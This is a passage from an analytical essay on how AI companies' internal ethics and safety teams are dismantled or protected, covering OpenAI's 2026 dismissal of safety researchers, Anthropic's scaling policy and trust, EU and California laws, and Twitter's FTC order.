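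The three responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The fullest account of both sides is an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working on commitments across companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

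OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work needed a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the dismissed staff had shared.

The case resembles Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in 2021, which also combined an alleged breach of security rules with a dispute about the employee's work. A company that holds a model capable of serious cyberattacks has good reasons to control information strictly, and OpenAI's invitation to METR to investigate one incident did not entitle every employee to send METR anything. But a vague rule can put people at risk when their job is to talk to outsiders. It would help to know what the three sent, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and whether colleagues who had shared similar material kept their jobs. Those facts also affect any legal protection the three might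 have as whistleblowers.

METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress that investigation, but they may make the next one harder. The three wrote that the company's communications about their departure had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure whether a document is too sensitive to share may now decide not to ask. It is not clear who took over Balesni's work with other companies, and neither side suggested that OpenAI had withdrawn its framework.

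### How the teams compare

The safety teams have not lasted longer than the ethics teams. The table leaves out AGI Readiness and Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose start dates are less clear.

| Team | Started | Closed | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | 2018 | September 2022 | Most stayed at Meta in other teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2020 | November 2023 | Most moved to generative AI |
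| Twitter, machine learning ethics | 2021 | November 2022 | Twitter dismissed all but one |
| Twitch, responsible AI | 2022 | March 2023 | Twitch laid them off |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Leaders left, and others joined wider research |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | All seven moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Specialists report to the head of safety |

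There are only a few cases, and OpenAI often reorganises other parts of the company too. For example, it has closed Sora, its video app. A fairer test would compare its safety teams with its other research teams of the same age and size.

Several of the reasons resemble those given in 2022 and 2023. Brockman's "deeper integration" is similar to Meta's and Microsoft's talk of moving ethics closer to product development. Altman's campaign against side quests resembles Meta's wish to do more with less, though OpenAI was preparing to sell shares rather than making mass layoffs. Executives who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe don't necessarily protect the people who study that risk. They may conclude that the safest course is for a careful company to build it first, and give the computing power to the people building it.

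OpenAI now has a published rule that requires it to stop in specified circumstances, which Twitter did not have. It also faces more outside pressure to follow such a rule. The Financial Times reported that the Hugging Face incident helped prompt the US government to restrict the release of powerful models. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to establish common rules on transparency, support independent assessments and help laboratories coordinate the pace of development. Common rules would suit OpenAI commercially, since it has less to lose from a pause if its rivals must pause too.

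The framework still gives the final decision to the company's leaders. They evidently accepted restrictions on Astra just after one of the company's models had caused a public scandal. A recommendation to delay a profitable model when there had been no recent scandal would be a harder test of the Safety Advisory Group's influence. If OpenAI published how often its leaders had rejected the group's advice, and why, outsiders could judge that influence without guessing from who has left.

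## What could protect an internal ethics or safety function

OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 under a policy that its leaders had approved and could change. Most protections for ethics and safety work share this weakness to some degree. They differ in who can end the work or remove the people doing it, how quickly they can do so, whom the company has to tell, and what the company would lose as a result.

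### A company's own promise

A company's promise about its own conduct is the weakest protection. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. The company promised to pause developing and releasing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

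Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

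In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It would also eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI governance, disliked the change at first and then came round to much of it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. If a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own. They had therefore thought a pause unlikely anyway. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to find danger. Suppose its tests left staff half sure that a model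 had crossed a threshold. Saying so could have stopped the project, so everyone would have been tempted to prefer the reassuring interpretation. (Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.)

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The escape clause is only a partial defence, because Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, as Williams and Freund acknowledge.

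Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition is met. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

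Changing the policy is easy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic lists three further versions between February and the end of May. The only penalty is to the company's reputation, and the company still raised a record $81.3 billion in its November public share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

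The policy also protects safeguards better than it protects the people who work on them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum budget. This is a good idea, but OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team shows that such a figure needs a precise definition and somebody outside the team's management to check it.

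### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to change. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and holds a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that they could choose four of the seven directors in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists one empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

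Anthropic's corporate structure is a strong defence against the sort of takeover that ended Twitter's ethics team. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Musk had offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose and the people it affects. Anyone who bought every share offered to the public would also still hold less than half the votes and could not choose most of the directors.

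The trust offers less protection if the people already in charge change their minds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, the trust mainly keeps outside investors from taking control. Yet Microsoft and OpenAI closed teams without any change of owner, under chief executives who were there when the teams were set up.

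Shareholders could already change the trust before the sale. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that, as a "failsafe", a large enough majority can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot check the current figure because the trust agreement is not public. The same post describes how a vacancy weakened the trust's position. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors it had chosen and three it had not, and the chief executive could break a tie.

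Trustees also have few ways to help a particular team. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. Their one direct power under the scaling policy is that the trust, as well as the board, must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. But if managers moved half the safety researchers to product work, the trustees could only advise against it or replace directors, and few trustees would dismiss a director over a reorganisation.

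A board committee is closer to the work. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. Such a committee could ask each quarter how many safety staff had left and which tests had not been done, provided that staff could talk to it without going through the chief executive. Its formal powers may matter less than its support inside the company. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later.

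Directors who neglect the public benefit face little penalty. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a substantial stake sue over the balancing duty, so a member of the public whom the company has harmed cannot sue over it. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

### What the law protects

Four laws come closer to protecting ethics or safety work, though none mentions an ethics team. Where the table gives two figures for a fine, the higher one applies.

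| Law | What it protects | Limit on removal or change | Who must be told | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The data protection officer | No dismissal for doing the job | The regulator, who must have the officer's contact details | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act | The head of compliance at a very large platform | The management body must approve a removal first | The European Commission and a national regulator, who must have the head's name | 6% of worldwide turnover |
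| EU AI Act | Risk assessment of the most powerful models, but no particular post | None, if the work continues | The EU's AI Office, about serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | A published safety framework, and some staff who report dangers | The company must follow its framework until it changes it | The public, within 30 days of a major change | $1 million per violation |

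The data protection officer has the most personal protection. Companies that monitor people on a large scale must appoint one to advise them on privacy law and check that they obey it. Under Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the officer takes no instructions about how to do this, reports to the highest level of management, and "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for doing the job. If an officer objects to a company's plan to train a model on private messages, the company can overrule the objection but can't sack the officer for making it. It can still dismiss an officer who does the job badly. The protection covers only work on personal data, so it would not have helped Microsoft's researchers when they worried about painters' livelihoods.

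The Digital Services Act applies stricter duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 41, the head of compliance at such a platform "shall not be removed without prior approval of the management body". This should stop an executive from removing a critic without the board's knowledge, but it would do little against a new owner who controls the board. Musk made himself Twitter's sole director within days of buying it, so he could have approved such a removal himself had the rule applied then.

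The rest of that law may protect ethics work better than Article 41 does. Very large platforms must assess each year whether their systems, including their recommendation algorithms, endanger fundamental rights or public debate. They must then reduce any risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Rumman Chowdhury's team did similar work at Twitter when no law required it. An owner could still dismiss such a team, but would now need someone else to do the assessment.

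The AI Act takes the same approach to powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and it covers company organisation in more detail. Signatories agree to make particular people responsible for managing risk and to give them enough staff, money and computing power. This resembles OpenAI's promise to Superalignment, except that a regulator can ask whether the company has kept it. "Enough" is still a matter of opinion, and Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

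California's SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's February change would probably have met that standard, since it published both the same day, though it uses a separate document to comply with the law. The fine is also small for the largest companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

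### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 may matter more for its whistleblower rules, which protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The rules also protect them when they report a breach of SB 53 itself. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

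A rule that puts much of the burden of proof on the company would help in cases like Margaret Mitchell's at Google, where the employer gives a respectable reason for a dismissal and the employee suspects another. Such a rule makes sense because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might find it hard to rely on this law for anything they sent to METR, even if they were right about the danger.

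SB 53 also leaves out most ethics staff. For example, a tester might find that a company's model rejects more loan applications from Black customers. SB 53 wouldn't apply because the tester doesn't work on catastrophic risks, although California's general whistleblower law would probably protect a report to the authorities about illegal discrimination. If the same tester found that a chatbot makes lonely users more isolated, there might be no broken law to report. The European Union's whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act, but they too are mainly about breaches of law.

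Companies can offer more than the law requires. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, staff can report a breach anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The promise covers speaking to journalists and outside researchers, which SB 53 does not. Because these protections are the company's own policy, the board can change them.

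None of these rules stops a company from closing a team. A whistleblower law helps a person whom the company has punished, but that help often comes after a long court case. If a company closes a team of 20 to save money, and nobody on it has reported anything, there is no retaliation to prove.

### Twitter and the Federal Trade Commission

Twitter's privacy and security staff had a legal order behind their work, which its ethics team lacked. The order came from a May 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in which Twitter paid $150 million. Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. The court order dealt partly with breaches of an earlier order from 2011 (FTC, 2022).

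TV Technology's *Twitter Fined $150M for Violating User Privacy* reports that Twitter had new duties to run a comprehensive privacy and security programme, examine the risks of new products, limit its employees' access to personal data and tell the FTC about breaches. These duties belonged to the company, so they still applied after Musk bought it.

The FTC's order on Twitter did not keep the three officers most responsible for it in their jobs. About two weeks after the takeover, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, resigned, as did the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer. Their departures did not require anyone's permission. A company lawyer warned colleagues, in a message that The Verge published, that engineers would now have to certify their own compliance. MediaPost's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas FTC Over Twitter Probe* reports that the FTC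 said it was following events "with deep concern".

The order had more effect on those who stayed. That winter Musk invited several writers to examine the company's past content decisions for a series of posts known as the Twitter Files. According to a February 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to House Republicans, Musk told employees to take actions that would have violated the order. MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* reports her conclusion that "longtime information security employees" stepped in and protected users' private information. The writers did not get direct access to internal systems. Employees used the systems for them, according to Sun Journal.

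Khan was defending her agency when she wrote this. A year earlier, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) had suggested that political pressure lay behind the FTC's inquiry, noting that seven Democratic senators and a campaign group that once employed Khan had urged the agency to act against Twitter. If employees prevented a breach, as Khan found, the inquiry had uncovered less wrongdoing than its supporters expected, but the agency had been right to worry. BNN Bloomberg (2024) noted that the investigation was still open.

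The letter doesn't establish that the employees acted because of the court order. Good security staff might have refused to give outsiders free access to private messages anyway. But the employees could tell Musk that the company would be violating the order, months after it had paid $150 million for a similar offence. That argument did not depend on his opinion of privacy. The ethics workers in the interview studies found lawyers' objections unusually effective for the same reason.

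An FTC order offers protection only to the extent that the agency enforces it, and the order can be changed. In May 2026 the company petitioned the FTC to reopen the case. Twitter (2026) described the problems behind the 2011 order as "specific, bounded failures" by a young company.

### Objections

A protected officer's checks may become a formality. Companies choose their own data protection officers, so a firm that cannot dismiss a difficult one can avoid appointing one. It can also give the job to someone in no position to criticise. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a retail company €525,000 because its officer had to check decisions he had made himself in another role. The fine shows that regulators do enforce the rule against such conflicts of interest, though the amount was modest. Meta's experience is more worrying, because the company automated most of its privacy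 reviews even though they were backed by an FTC settlement.

Even an unimaginative compliance officer leaves a record. If an officer writes each year that nobody has tested a system in Arabic, a regulator or a new manager can find the warning later. When a company closes a team, the team's knowledge may disappear. Nobody knows how often these records change a product. One way to find out would be to compare platforms just above and just below 45 million users, the threshold at which the Digital Services Act's stricter duties begin. If the platforms above it fixed more of the faults that outsiders reported, the duties would probably be part of the reason. Few platforms are close to the threshold, though, so the result might be unclear.

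Legal duties can also narrow the work to what an auditor can check, the problem that Ahlawat and colleagues called "minimum viable ethics". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A race filter on a dating site or a biased cropping tool would not count. A company with a fixed budget might move its ethicists to the work that the law requires and leave nobody to ask about other harms.

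The Digital Services Act shows that a law can require companies to answer broader questions, but a company can respond with a long, vague report. More specific reporting requirements would help. For example, a regulator could require each large platform to report how often it wrongly hides harmless posts in each major language or dialect, and let researchers check a sample. This would cover only one kind of harm, but it would continue work that Twitter's ethics team used to do.

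The most serious objection to protecting these teams is that owners, who take the financial risk, are entitled to reorganise their companies. Some ethics teams are probably ineffective, and a law that made every team permanent would protect those too. Even a well-run team may no longer suit a company that has changed.

European courts have already dealt with the conflict between protecting an internal oversight role and letting a company reorganise. Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018 during a reorganisation because it planned to outsource the work. German law allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, and a reorganisation was not enough. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that countries may protect these officers more strongly than the EU's data protection regulation does, as long as companies can still remove one who is unqualified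 or fails to do the job. Protection this strong would be hard to justify for an ethics team of 30.

A lighter rule could protect the work while letting managers decide how to organise their staff. Before closing or moving a team that assesses serious risks, a company would have to tell its board and a regulator which tasks the team performed, who would take over each one, and how much time they would have for it. Under this rule, Meta could still have scattered its ethicists and Google could still have moved 90 people to global affairs, but both would have had to say who would take on the work. A regulator could have returned a year later to check whether those people were doing it. The rule would add little work for a company that had planned the change properly. It would be more of a burden on a small start-up, which is a good reason to apply it only to the largest developers and platforms.
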